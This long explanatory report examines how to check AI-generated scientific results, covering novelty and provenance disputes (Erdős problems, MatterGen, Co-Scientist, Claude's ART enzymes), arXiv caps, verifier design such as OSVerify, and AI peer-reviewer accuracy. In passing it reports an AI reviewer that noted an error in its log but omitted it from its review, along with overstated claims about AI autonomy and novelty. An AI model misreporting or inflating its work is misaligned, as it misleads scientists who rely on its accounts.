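| Run the trial and treat everyone outside it in the meantime | 738 |
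| The same, but early access delays the result by a year | About 680 |

Waiting for the trial loses 16 lives on average, while never running it loses more than 500. But if the drug turns out to work, about 160 patients will have died because they had to wait for it. Early access is the best policy here only if it doesn't slow the trial. It often does, because patients who can get a drug from their doctor have little reason to accept a one-in-two chance of a placebo.

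The numbers depend on the disease. A useless drug does less harm to people who would otherwise die within months, and the case for early access is stronger for them than for people with a slow disease and decent existing treatments. The heart drugs of the 1980s had the worst combination of conditions. They were widely used, the surrogate endpoint was plausible, and no trial counted deaths until thousands of people had taken them.

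The trial itself can sometimes be much faster. British researchers began the RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments in March 2020, using a simple design that ordinary hospitals could follow. By mid-June they had found that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths within 28 days from 41% to 29% among patients on ventilators. They could count deaths because the outcome came quickly. Outcomes in pulmonary fibrosis and macular degeneration take longer, but when a new drug is scarce, doctors can still use a similar approach, choosing at random who receives it first and comparing those patients with the ones still waiting.

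## Checking that a result is new and where it came from

A successful trial could show that ripasudil protects sight, but not whether Robin was the first to suggest it. Separate checks have to establish whether anyone had found the result before and whether the AI got it from them. These questions can have different answers, though people often confuse them. A model can rediscover an old result it has never seen, as humans often do. It can also be the first to publish an idea it picked up from somebody's private files.

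| Check | What it can rule out | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Search the literature under other names | A clear, well-indexed earlier publication | Unpublished work, or a result that nobody stated in full |
| Ask specialists | Results that circulate informally | Work by people nobody asked, or who prefer to keep quiet |
| Search the training data | A close copy of the answer | A paraphrase, a translation, or data outside the searched set |
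| Read the prompts and logs | An answer that someone supplied during the work | An answer that the model learned in training |
| Rerun with a model whose training ended before the earlier work | That the model needed the earlier work, if the rerun succeeds | Very little if it fails, since an older model may just be weaker |

Only the second check has much chance of finding unpublished work. Suppose an AI system produces 100 correct results, of which 30 are already in print, 10 are in another group's unpublished files, and 60 are new. A literature search that finds 80% of the published ones leaves 76 results, of which 79% are new. A perfect search leaves 70, of which 86% are new, and the developers have to ask people to raise that share further.

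### Searching under other names

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,000 of Paul Erdős's problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on 11 others. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site lists a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers. Weil deleted the post. A few days earlier his colleague Sébastien Bubeck had accurately described a similar find as a literature search that turned up a 20-year-old solution to problem 339.

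A quick keyword search will miss many earlier solutions, since even the person who keeps the list missed ten. The earlier paper may use different terms, be in another language, or prove something more general without mentioning the problem. It therefore helps to search for the content of a result. For a theorem, that means equivalent and stronger statements, for a material the composition and crystal structure, and for a gene the DNA sequence.

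Even then, a result can follow easily from published work that nobody has combined. In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro produced a proof for Erdős problem 281. A contributor to Bloom's site then showed that the answer follows quickly from two much older theorems, one of them from a 1936 paper that Erdős co-wrote. The model's proof took a different route, so it wasn't a copy, but the problem had been much closer to solved than anyone had noticed.

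### Searching the training data

Microsoft's MatterGen proposes crystals with properties a user requests. In January 2025, its developers reported in *Nature* that a laboratory had made one of its designs, the tantalum chromium oxide TaCr₂O₆. They had requested a stiffness (bulk modulus) of 200 gigapascals and measured 169.

The chemist Mikkel Juelsholt later argued that the laboratory had made Ta½Cr½O₂, a compound reported in 1972 and included in MatterGen's training data. In the known compound, tantalum and chromium share the same positions at random, the same kind of disorder that critics suspected in the A-Lab's products. The charges also support his argument. Tantalum usually has a charge of +5 and oxygen −2, so chromium in the known formula would have a charge of +3, its most common. In the supposedly new formula, chromium would need an average charge of +3.5, which is unusual.

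Juelsholt could check this because MatterGen was trained on public collections of crystal structures. A match shows that the compound wasn't new, but it doesn't prove that the model copied it, because a model that has learned general rules from a collection may also reproduce structures from that collection.

The same check is much harder for language models. The non-profit Ai2 publishes the training text of its OLMo models and a tool for searching it, but companies keep the training data of the strongest models secret. A developer can search its own data, but outsiders have to trust the answer. A search for exact wording would also miss a solution written in different notation, so a careful searcher would look for the key steps of the argument as well as its conclusion.

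### Reading the prompts and logs

In February 2025 the microbiologist José Penadés of Imperial College London told the BBC that Google's Co-Scientist had reached in two days a conclusion that had taken his team about a decade. His team studies stretches of DNA that travel between bacteria inside protein shells. To enter a new cell, a shell needs a tail, which it takes from a phage (a virus that infects bacteria). The team wanted to know how the same DNA had reached so many different species. It had concluded, but not yet published, that the shells can use tails from many kinds of phage, and that the tail determines which bacteria a shell can enter.

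Co-Scientist ranked this hypothesis first of five. Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and Google said it did not.

The answer was partly in the material his team had supplied. New Scientist reported that this included the team's 2023 paper, whose title says that these pieces of DNA steal phage tails. The researchers thought then that the shells took tails only from phages infecting the same cell, but they later found that shells can also pick up loose tails outside it. Co-Scientist therefore only had to drop one restriction from a published idea. That was useful, because the restriction had misled the people who knew the subject best. But it was a much smaller step than the team's decade of work, most of which went into experiments that Co-Scientist did not do.

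Anyone with the prompt and the list of supplied papers could have seen this on the first day. But logs can't show what a model learned in training, which is the main difficulty in the dispute over Claude's enzyme system.

### Claude's search

*Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes Anthropic's search for unusual systems built around reverse transcriptases, in which Claude examined the DNA directly. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Biotechnologists use them widely, and in bacteria they often work with a partner protein and with RNA made from neighbouring DNA. Ordinary software sorts these systems by features that people choose in advance, so it misses unusual features that nobody thought to look for.

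The survey covered 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The agents gathered more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20 of them, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) cites the technical report's figures of 949 agent sessions, 215.6 million tokens and 21.5 hours.

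An agent noticed a row of evenly spaced repeats in the DNA beside an unusual reverse transcriptase from a jumbo phage, a phage with a very large genome. Each repeating unit is about 200 DNA letters long, and a gene for a partner protein of unknown function lies nearby. Anthropic calls the combination array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统* (张, 2026) describes how the agent compared the system with known families, counted the repeats and searched the literature before passing it to people for review.

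The existence of the array is the most secure part of the claim, since anyone with the phage's DNA sequence can count the repeats. Anthropic's scientists also found that the array is highly active when the phage infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, producing separate short pieces of RNA. The separate pieces are better evidence than activity alone, because phages pack their genomes tightly and infected cells copy most of a phage's DNA into RNA at some point. They suggest that something starts or cuts the RNA at regular intervals.

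Yoon and colleagues think these RNAs may direct the enzyme, but they have not shown that the enzyme works. As a basic test, researchers could mix the purified enzyme with RNA and the building blocks of DNA, then look for new DNA. The control would be a version of the enzyme with its active site disabled. To learn what the system does for the phage, they could delete the array or the partner gene and see whether infection changes. When Anthropic last revised its announcement, on 28 October, it still described the function as unknown. The claim about the array is probably correct, but the explanation is only a hypothesis.

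### Who knew first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, the Copenhagen biologist who disputes the claim, first found these enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022. His team nicknamed them "jumbotrons" but had not published its findings. According to Bot Mutiny, he told The New York Times that the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. In an interview carried by Sabah's *Yapay zekadan 'çalıntı bilimsel keşif' iddiası* (2026), he said that the overlap included the same genes in the same viruses, not only similar protein families.

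Anthropic replied that it was not aware of any earlier published work describing ART. Both statements can be true, because Mestre is talking about unpublished work, which no literature search could have found. A search for "jumbotrons" would not have found Anthropic's "ART" either.

Specialists could have helped check whether the result was new. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told The New York Times that "many of us know about these systems", but it isn't clear how many people knew about the repeats as well as the enzyme. Anthropic had already acknowledged that earlier studies identified the enzyme, and claimed only that Claude appeared to be the first to notice the array and the partner protein. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also acknowledged that a system found earlier at Stanford was similar in some ways. Feng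 Zhang of MIT, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, reviewed the work and called it "genuinely intriguing", but one reviewer can't know about every other group's unpublished results.

The most important comparison, between Mestre's files and Anthropic's finding, would be fairly easy to make. Mestre says he kept drafts of his dissertation and analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and he also used Google Drive and Slack. Services like these record when someone created or changed a file. A neutral biologist could read the dated files in confidence and say whether they describe the array, the partner gene and the same viruses. Until someone does, the safest conclusion is that Anthropic was probably the first to publish the pattern but probably not the first to see it. If Mestre's files contain what he says, his team found the pattern first but had not made it public.

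### Whether Mestre's work reached Claude

Mestre was first, but that doesn't show that Claude learned of the system from him. He told CNN that it was "essentially the same finding", but he doesn't accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and says he can't demonstrate that it did, as Recul recounts. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on much more human direction and existing knowledge than the word "autonomous" implies.

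His work could have reached the search by several routes. Anthropic might have trained Claude on his conversations. The company denies this, saying that Claude "was also not trained on any user transcripts" and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. The denial goes further than its general policy requires. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* (2026) says that the company may train on consumers' chats if they allow it, and in some cases on chats flagged for safety review. The policy excludes raw files from connected services such as Google Drive, but not text that a user copies into a chat. Whether it allowed training on Mestre's drafts therefore depends on his account type, his settings and how he shared each document.

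An agent might also have opened his files during the search. This seems very unlikely, because connecting an account to Claude gives access only to that user's sessions. If it had happened, it would appear in the logs. Ordinary conversation is the hardest route to check. If many specialists knew about these systems, someone at Anthropic could have heard of them at a conference and, without thinking much about it, chosen reverse transcriptases as a promising place to look.

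The last possibility is coincidence, which is more likely than it sounds. Two groups that both examined the DNA beside this enzyme would find the same repeats and report the same genes in the same viruses, because that is where the system is. The match Mestre describes would be almost certain whether or not Claude had copied him, so it is good evidence that the findings are the same but hardly any evidence of copying.

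Arbitrary details would be more revealing. Mapmakers used to include invented streets to catch copyists, since a rival who surveyed the town would never draw them. If Claude's sessions contained the word "jumbotron", repeated a mistake from Mestre's drafts or divided the array at the same arbitrary point, coincidence would be a poor explanation. The only practical way to find such details is to search the logs, since as ordinary prose their 215.6 million tokens would take one person about five years to read.

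Yoon and colleagues give two pieces of evidence about how Claude noticed the array. The session transcripts show the agent examining the DNA itself, and the researchers traced its recognition of the repeats to signals inside the model, Mythos 5, that respond to repeated DNA. This makes it much more plausible that Claude saw the repeats in the sequence in front of it instead of remembering them. Training could still have made the agent more inclined to look there or to think the pattern important, but the CRISPR literature would be enough to teach a model that repeats beside an enzyme are interesting.

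Anthropic could test this further by giving the same task to a model whose training ended before Mestre first discussed the repeats with Claude. A success would show that a model can find the array without his conversations. One failure would show little, because an agent with a 30% chance of noticing the array on each run would miss it 70% of the time. Ten reruns would find it at least once about 97% of the time. It would make sense to start with the DNA around this one enzyme rather than repeat the whole survey.

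Planted arrays would be an even better test. Researchers could take the DNA around 100 ordinary reverse transcriptases, insert artificial repeats beside 50 of them, and count how often the model that made the find flags the DNA with and without repeats. The model couldn't have learned about these repeats from a user's conversation, because they didn't exist before the test. If it flagged most of the planted arrays, there would be no need to suppose that it had help finding the real one. If it flagged almost none, Mestre's suspicion would deserve more weight.

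### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic's descriptions of its own role differ. Its announcement says its scientists were involved only in the initial prompt and the laboratory work, whereas Amodei wrote that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely". According to Bot Mutiny, the more detailed technical report describes a search that ran without human intervention, then a second phase in which people directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code.

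| Stage | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Choosing reverse transcriptases as the subject | People |
| Narrowing the candidates to 20 reports | Claude |
| Noticing the array beside the enzyme | Claude |
| Reviewing the reports | People |
| Further analysis | People directed it; Claude wrote and ran the code |
| Laboratory experiments | People |

"Autonomous" fairly describes the second and third rows but is misleading for the project as a whole. Mestre objects even to the narrower use, because the task was limited and experts had already computed the dataset Claude analysed. He told Anadolu Agency, in the interview Sabah carried, that he would call it AI-assisted work even if Claude had reached the result entirely independently of his own. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin similarly told CNN that such systems are very good at "grunt work" when experts direct them. He pointed out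 that Anthropic's team had plenty of that expertise, since four of the paper's six authors are experienced molecular biologists.

Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thinks something has changed, because an agent took a broad instruction and used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. He is right about that step, because normally a specialist would look at the raw sequence and decide that a feature nobody had listed was worth reporting.

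How much credit that step deserves depends on how hard it was. Programs that find repeated DNA have existed for decades, and running one over the same 3,500 candidates would be more informative than further debate about the word "autonomous". If the program ranked ART near the top, a biologist with the right idea could have found it in an afternoon. If it produced thousands of equally striking repeats, picking out ART would look like a real contribution.

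### Whether a pattern is a discovery

Some biologists accept that Claude noticed the array but deny that it discovered anything. One of them wrote in a widely shared post, which the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed, that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. On this view, the discovery comes when someone works out what the system does. MITテクノロジーレビュー's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* describes the reaction.

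Both sides can cite the history of CRISPR. Japanese researchers noticed its repeats in 1987, but it took until 2007 for an experiment to show that they were part of a bacterial immune system, and until 2012 for anyone to turn that system into a programmable tool for cutting DNA. The first observation was necessary, but few people would call it the discovery of gene editing. Most odd repeats in DNA have presumably led nowhere, and people don't talk about those.

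A closer comparison is work from Zhang's own laboratory. According to MIT's McGovern Institute, his team searched for relatives of known systems and found more than 20,000 proteins, mostly in phages, beside regularly spaced repeats resembling those of CRISPR. The team also used AI, sorting its finds with a protein language model. But the researchers went on to establish that the repeats encode RNA guides that work with the proteins, which Anthropic has not done for ART.

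"Discovery" can reasonably mean either noticing something or understanding it, and ART is a discovery only in the first sense. ART's importance is still unknown. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results are preliminary and don't demonstrate gene editing. Anthropic doesn't claim they do, but comparing ART to CRISPR in the headline encouraged readers to expect gene editing.

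### Closed training data

Mossel (2026) argues in *The Refutability Gap* that announcements like these are not rigorous scientific claims because outsiders cannot refute them. The argument starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's principle that a scientific statement must be open to disproof. Companies keep their training data closed, so nobody outside can check whether an answer was already in it. Even an open dataset might contain the answer in another language or form. Companies also update their models, which can make an experiment impossible to repeat, and they rarely publish full transcripts or failed attempts. Mossel would require the training code, a searchable copy of the training data, the model itself and the complete log of prompts and responses.

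Novelty claims can be refuted without access to the model's training data. Bloom refuted Weil's claim even though GPT-5's training data is closed. A single earlier paper is enough to show that a result isn't new, whether or not the model ever read it. Nobody can prove that no earlier work exists, since it could be unpublished, but this is also true of human discoveries.

Mossel's own examples support this reply. Experts could criticise GNoME's crystals because they could examine the predictions. Mossel also cites AlphaTensor, a Google DeepMind system credited in 2022 with new methods of matrix multiplication, and says that researchers later found some of them with standard search techniques. That shows that people could have found the methods without AlphaTensor, but it doesn't show that anyone had done so before AlphaTensor, as a challenge to their novelty would require.

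The argument is much stronger against the claim that a model worked something out rather than recalled it. The missing evidence is in the training data, and outsiders can't easily test a company's denial. Mossel also discusses a project in which researchers used Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and warns that one participant's insight could leak into another's session. Mestre has a similar worry about two parties who were strangers, one of whom owned the model.

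This kind of claim can still be tested. Planted arrays and reruns would provide evidence about Claude's ability without access to the training data. A company could also keep a frozen copy of the model for an outside examiner, so that updates wouldn't interfere with testing and the model wouldn't have to be released to everyone. Full publication would be better for science, but no leading company will follow a rule requiring it, so the rule would do little to help readers judge the next announcement. Companies would find it harder to refuse tests they could run in a week than to refuse full publication.

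### When origin matters

Defenders of AI companies often reply that a useful result stays useful wherever it came from. They're right about the result itself. GPT-5's literature search corrected Bloom's list and may have saved mathematicians from working on solved problems. The tantalum–chromium oxide is just as stiff whether chemists first made it in 1972 or 2025. If ART turns out to edit genes, its value to patients won't depend on who first saw the repeats.

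Where a solution came from matters a great deal for predicting what the system will do next. Suppose a company announces that its model solved 20 problems, and 15 of the solutions turn out to be in the training data. A laboratory that wants help with unsolved problems should judge the model by the other five. The 15 are good evidence that the model can find forgotten work, which is a different skill and one that some laboratories might reasonably pay more for.

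Whether a result is new also matters for credit. The experts who accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof made this point when they objected to its treatment of earlier work. Someone finishing a doctorate can lose a publication or a job by being second. An inventor can lose a patent, because patent offices reject inventions that someone has already made public.

Researchers who fear losing credit may also stop sharing drafts with AI systems. Mestre has stopped using Claude, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026). He wants companies to ask for explicit consent, keep the data a model processes during use separate from its training data, and let users audit which connected services an agent can access. Records of data use and access would also help Anthropic, which has so far had to ask people to take its denial on trust.

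## Deciding what scarce experts should check

Many of the checks described so far require an expert to read a definition, interpret an X-ray pattern or compare two sets of files. AI systems produce candidates much faster than experts can check them, so somebody has to decide which ones the experts will check.

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that the effort of writing a paper used to discourage careless work, because even a merely plausible paper took expertise and time. AI has removed much of that effort without making papers correspondingly easier to check. An author also writes a paper only once, while everyone who wants to rely on it has to check it again. If 30 readers each spend four hours checking the argument of a paper that took an afternoon to generate, they spend 120 hours in total.

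### arXiv's cap

arXiv is the largest site for preprints, papers that authors post without waiting for peer review. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The last of these figures came with almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. On 1 October arXiv limited every submitter to two papers a calendar month, as a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small share of authors send in many low-quality papers, which can delay everyone else's by days or weeks.

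Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, compared with nearly 3% a month over the previous two years. One month of data is too little to show whether the cap slowed growth.

The cap is easy to get round. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects to the principle of a cap because it makes the amount of science entering the record depend on volunteers' spare time rather than on how much good science people are doing. Rejected papers also count towards the limit.

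Avasthi is right that the cap is crude, since it treats a careful researcher's third paper of the month the same as a careless researcher's. Its main advantage is that prolific authors have to choose which papers to send, and they know their papers better than any moderator does. At two papers a month, one person would need 30 years to submit the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released in October.

### Five successes out of how many?

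Suppose a company announces that its system has solved five open problems. If the system tried ten, it solves about half of such problems, and an expert could reasonably spend a day reading its next answer. If it tried 1,000, its success rate is 0.5%.

The five successes are also less believable if the company made many attempts. If its reviewers accept 1% of wrong solutions, they would accept 0.05 on average out of five wrong solutions, but about ten out of 995. A system that can't solve anything would be expected to get about ten solutions accepted in 1,000 attempts, which is more than the five announced.

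*Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) gives an unusually complete count of results from Aletheia, a Google DeepMind agent that writes, checks and revises proofs in ordinary language. The researchers ran it on 700 problems that Thomas Bloom's website listed as open. An AI verifier filtered the candidate solutions, and people graded those that remained.

| Stage | Number | Share of graded responses |
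|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 | – |
| Responses sent to people | 212 | – |
| Responses people could grade | 200 | 100% |
| Flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| Correct in the sense intended | 13 | 6.5% |

The last two rows differ by fifty responses, which correctly answered a question that Erdős can't have meant, for example because the wording allowed a trivial case. A proof assistant would have accepted a formal version of any of these answers.

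Eight of the 13 turned out to have solutions in the literature already, leaving five that seemed new. Feng and colleagues had first counted six, but they reclassified one as a rediscovery within a week of posting the study, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) counts only four. Searching the literature was the hardest step. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because few people had looked at them rather than because they were difficult.

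*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against dividing 13 by 700 and calling the result, about 2%, Aletheia's success rate, because the 13 mix new proofs with old ones and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open. For planning experts' time, the more useful ratio is 200 graded responses for five new solutions, or 40 per solution. Newer systems probably need far fewer.

The study can't show how many correct solutions the AI verifier rejected, because people graded only the responses it passed. Auditing a small random sample of the rejected responses would have helped. For example, if experts had graded 60 of them and found none correct, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of all rejected responses were correct.

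### Dividing 40 expert hours

Suppose a team has 40 hours of expert time and 100 candidates, 10 of which are true. Each check always gives the right answer and takes eight hours, so the experts can check five candidates. If they choose at random, they confirm 0.5 true results on average.

Now suppose a filter first passes 90% of the true candidates and 20% of the false ones. That leaves 9 true candidates and 18 false ones. A third of those left are true, so five checks confirm about 1.7 true results on average. The filter discards one true candidate, but this hardly matters when experts don't have time to check most of the other nine. They would confirm more true results without the filter only if they had time for more than 90 checks.

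With so little time, a stricter filter works even better. One that passed half the true candidates and 2% of the false ones would leave about five true and two false, so five checks would confirm about 3.7 true ones on average. The acceptable loss of true results therefore depends on how many candidates the experts can check. Losing half is fine for a team that will only ever check five, but it would be a bad mistake for a team that intends to check everything that passes, or one looking for a single result too valuable to miss.

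### One-sided verification

*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) addresses the case where losing a true result is the worst mistake. A model generates many solutions to a hard problem, few of them are valid, and no program can reliably check them. An AI verifier rejects some, and experts read the rest.

In the notation used earlier, π is the share of candidates that are valid, r is the share of valid ones that the verifier accepts, and δ is its false-positive rate. The number of solutions that experts read for each valid one they find is

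1 + (1 − π)δ / (πr).

This is the reciprocal of the earlier formula for the chance that an accepted claim is true. For the 90%/20% filter above, it gives 1 + (0.9 × 0.2)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 3, which matches the 27 candidates for 9 true results.

"One-sided" means that only one kind of mistake has a set limit. The user sets the maximum share of valid solutions that the verifier may reject, τ, at 5% for example, and the verifier must reject as many invalid solutions as it can within that limit. Overall accuracy would be a poor goal because, if only 2% of solutions are valid, a verifier that rejects everything is 98% accurate but accepts no valid ones.

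Nie and colleagues' method, OSVerify, relies on the idea that it is easier to check a suspected error than to find one.

1. A model splits the solution in two, then splits each half again, unless a part is already too simple to divide.
2. For the whole solution and for each part, the model lists possible errors and explains how each could invalidate the solution. It always sees the full text, so it doesn't mistake a missing definition for an error.
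3. A *validator*, which can be the same model with different instructions, considers each suspected error 16 times. Each time it decides whether the error is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution.
4. The solution's score is the share of "serious" votes for its worst suspected error. If the score reaches a threshold, OSVerify rejects the solution.

Taking the worst error makes sense because one fatal mistake invalidates a proof. But each additional suspected error is another chance for the validator to wrongly reject a valid solution, so the method depends heavily on the validator. Nie and colleagues therefore also trained a validator by reinforcement learning on 1,687 suspected errors, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict.

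The tests of OSVerify covered three sets of mathematical solutions and used fairly weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability. The verifiers had no reference answers or proof assistant. In the comparison method, voting, the same model judges 16 times whether the whole solution is right. The table shows the share of invalid solutions each method rejected when it could reject at most 5% of the valid ones.

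| Model and method | Putnam competition | Hard2Verify | First Proof (research level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, voting | 38% | 69% | 36% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify | 70% | 85% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify with trained validator | 90% | 83% | 62% |
| GPT-5-mini, voting | 58% | 83% | 43% |
| GPT-5-mini, OSVerify | 83% | 86% | 60% |

Nie and colleagues report that, for gpt-oss-120b, OSVerify cuts the number of invalid solutions experts must read by 46% on average, or 57% with the trained validator. The same calculation for GPT-5-mini gives about 35%, so the benefit may shrink as models improve.

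The Putnam results are the least convincing. All 50 valid solutions are official ones, while AI models wrote all 58 invalid ones. A verifier could have scored better by recognising polished official writing, and training on more official Putnam solutions could have strengthened that tendency. Hard2Verify doesn't have this problem, because AI models wrote all its solutions, but OSVerify barely beat voting with GPT-5-mini on that test, and training the validator didn't help.

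Experts can still have a lot to read after a filter greatly reduces wasted reading. If 2% of solutions are valid, experts with no filter would read 50 solutions for each valid one. At gpt-oss-120b's First Proof rates, with the verifier keeping 95% of the valid solutions, they would read about 34 with voting, 23 with OSVerify and 20 with the trained validator.

### What OSVerify guarantees

The 5% limit in the table may not hold for new solutions, because Nie and colleagues chose each threshold using the same solutions they were testing. This makes both methods look better than they are. The test sets are also small. First Proof has only 35 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allows the verifier to reject at most one.

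They also ran a stricter test on the Putnam problems. They scored 100 other solutions already known to be valid, and set the threshold so that it would reject at most one of them. If a threshold really rejected more than 5% of valid solutions, the chance of seeing so few rejections would be

0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037,

or about 4%. On the test problems, this threshold rejected 2 of 50 valid solutions and 45 of 58 invalid ones. Voting could not meet the same standard without passing everything.

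This guarantee holds only if future valid solutions resemble the 100 used to set the threshold. That assumption is reasonable for a yearly competition but much harder to justify for open problems, which have no set of known valid solutions and where the most valuable proof may look least like earlier ones. The guarantee also depends on correct labels. Nie and colleagues re-examined the 42 Hard2Verify solutions that experts had marked valid and found that five were wrong.

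They also tried OSVerify on real research, with stronger models. It found a mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Human experts confirmed the mistakes, but the papers' main conclusions still held after repairs. This is good evidence that the method finds errors that other reviewers miss. But rejecting papers for such mistakes would have discarded 11 results that were essentially right, so a rejected proof should go back to its author with the suspected error attached. Used this way, alongside a problem-solving system, OSVerify helped produce proofs of three open conjectures related to the Langlands program, and experts confirmed the proofs.

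### How well model reviewers find errors

Outside mathematics, researchers test AI reviewers on papers with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, a test built from real errors that the papers' authors or a retraction notice had confirmed. The best model at the time, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of these errors, and only about 6% of the problems it reported matched a confirmed error. At that rate, an expert would have to examine about 16 reported problems to find one confirmed error. The 6% may understate o3's accuracy, because some of the other problems it reported could be real errors that nobody has confirmed.

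Most newer tests plant errors in existing papers because real errors are scarce and a model may find an old correction online. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a reviewer can't look up planted errors. In a typical case from *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the test's designers change a "2.25× speed-up" to 2.5× in one place and leave the original figure in the results.

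Scores on these tests depend heavily on how subtle the errors are. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Leading models found the first batch so easily that the test was useless, and the harder version relied partly on deleting text. A missing clause about how the researchers chose participants, for example, is harder to notice than a wrong number. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system found 27% of the errors planted in the findings, results or conclusions of 115 papers. That test used open models, so leading ones might do better. Some misses had little to do with reasoning, because the system noted the error in its working log but left it out of the review.

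Planted errors can also make model reviewers look better than they are. Models usually plant the errors, and *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) notes that they may choose kinds that other models easily notice. When people audited a sample of that benchmark's planted errors, only 82.5% were real errors. Many tests also ignore false alarms, so a reviewer that objected to every sentence would get a perfect score.

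In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve AI reviewers on them, also running each reviewer on clean copies to account for false alarms. One of the twelve, their own Skepthical, retrieves the papers behind citations, checks mathematics with algebra software and runs code to test numerical claims. On machine-learning papers, Skepthical found citation errors no more reliably than the best single model did, apparently because the models' training already covers that literature well. Retrieval probably helps most in fields that training covers less well, where experts are also hardest to find.

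When a reviewer misses most errors, a clean report is weak evidence that a paper is sound. Suppose half of all papers contain a serious error, and a reviewer finds 27% of those errors and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing wrong with a paper, the chance of a serious error falls only from 50% to 42%. A specific objection is much more useful, because an expert can check it without reading the whole paper.

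### Whether agreement between models counts

When six reviewers like this one all find nothing, the chance of a serious error falls to about 13% if their misses are unrelated, but stays at 42% if they all miss the same errors.

Repeated runs of one model tend to miss the same errors. When Nie and colleagues raised the number of votes from 16 to 64, the share of invalid Putnam solutions that gpt-oss-120b rejected went from 41% to 40%, and on First Proof the share didn't change. More votes give a better estimate of the model's usual verdict, but they don't make that verdict more accurate.

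Different models seem to overlap less. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* describes the errors that different models catch as "surprisingly uncorrelated", which is a good reason to use several. But that test covered ten papers in one field and didn't measure false alarms, which also accumulate as models are added. If six models each wrongly object to 10% of clean papers, independently of one another, 47% of clean papers will receive at least one objection.

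Twelve rounds of review by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro missed a mistake in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, an old problem in number theory. OSVerify later found it. If each round had even a 27% chance of catching the mistake, independently of the others, all 12 would miss it only about 2% of the time. Either the mistake was much harder to spot than most, or the rounds tended to miss the same mistakes. This is a single case, picked because OSVerify succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

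Agreement between models from different companies is best treated as partly independent evidence, and agreement between runs of one model as hardly independent at all. Developers can measure how much two models' misses overlap by planting errors and counting how many of the errors missed by the first model the second also misses. If each model misses 40% of the errors and their misses are independent, both would miss 16%. If the second model instead misses 70% of the errors that the first missed, both would miss 28%.

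### Who should pay for the checking

The practical case for automated review is strong. Experts can't read 40,000 preprints a month, and even a weak filter is better than choosing at random, as the 40-hour example shows. OSVerify used about 187,000 tokens per solution on Hard2Verify, which costs far less than a day of a mathematician's time. Models are also already reviewing papers. Ma cites a report in *Nature* that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for a major AI conference.

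Ma doubts that better AI will be enough. Paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems even when reliable ones exist, because they gain from anything that looks plausible enough to pass. A better generator also lets one person produce many more papers, but someone still has to apply a better verifier to each one. The alternative is to make claimants do more of the checking. Nie and colleagues report that the mathematician Henry Cohn considers it irresponsible to publish AI-generated solutions and leave others to verify them.

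Ma proposes that authors supply each paper with a "blueprint" that connects every claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author would do this work once, and every later reader would save time. If a blueprint takes ten hours to write and saves each reader an hour, it is worth writing for a paper that 50 people will check, but not for one that only three will.

Requiring work from claimants has drawbacks too. Ten hours is little work for a company with thousands of agents but a real burden for a doctoral student, so a uniform requirement could favour the organisations that produce the most candidates. AI can also write a plausible blueprint, in which case the blueprint no longer shows that the author took any care. It would still help if it made false claims easier to catch, but readers would have to check the blueprint as well.

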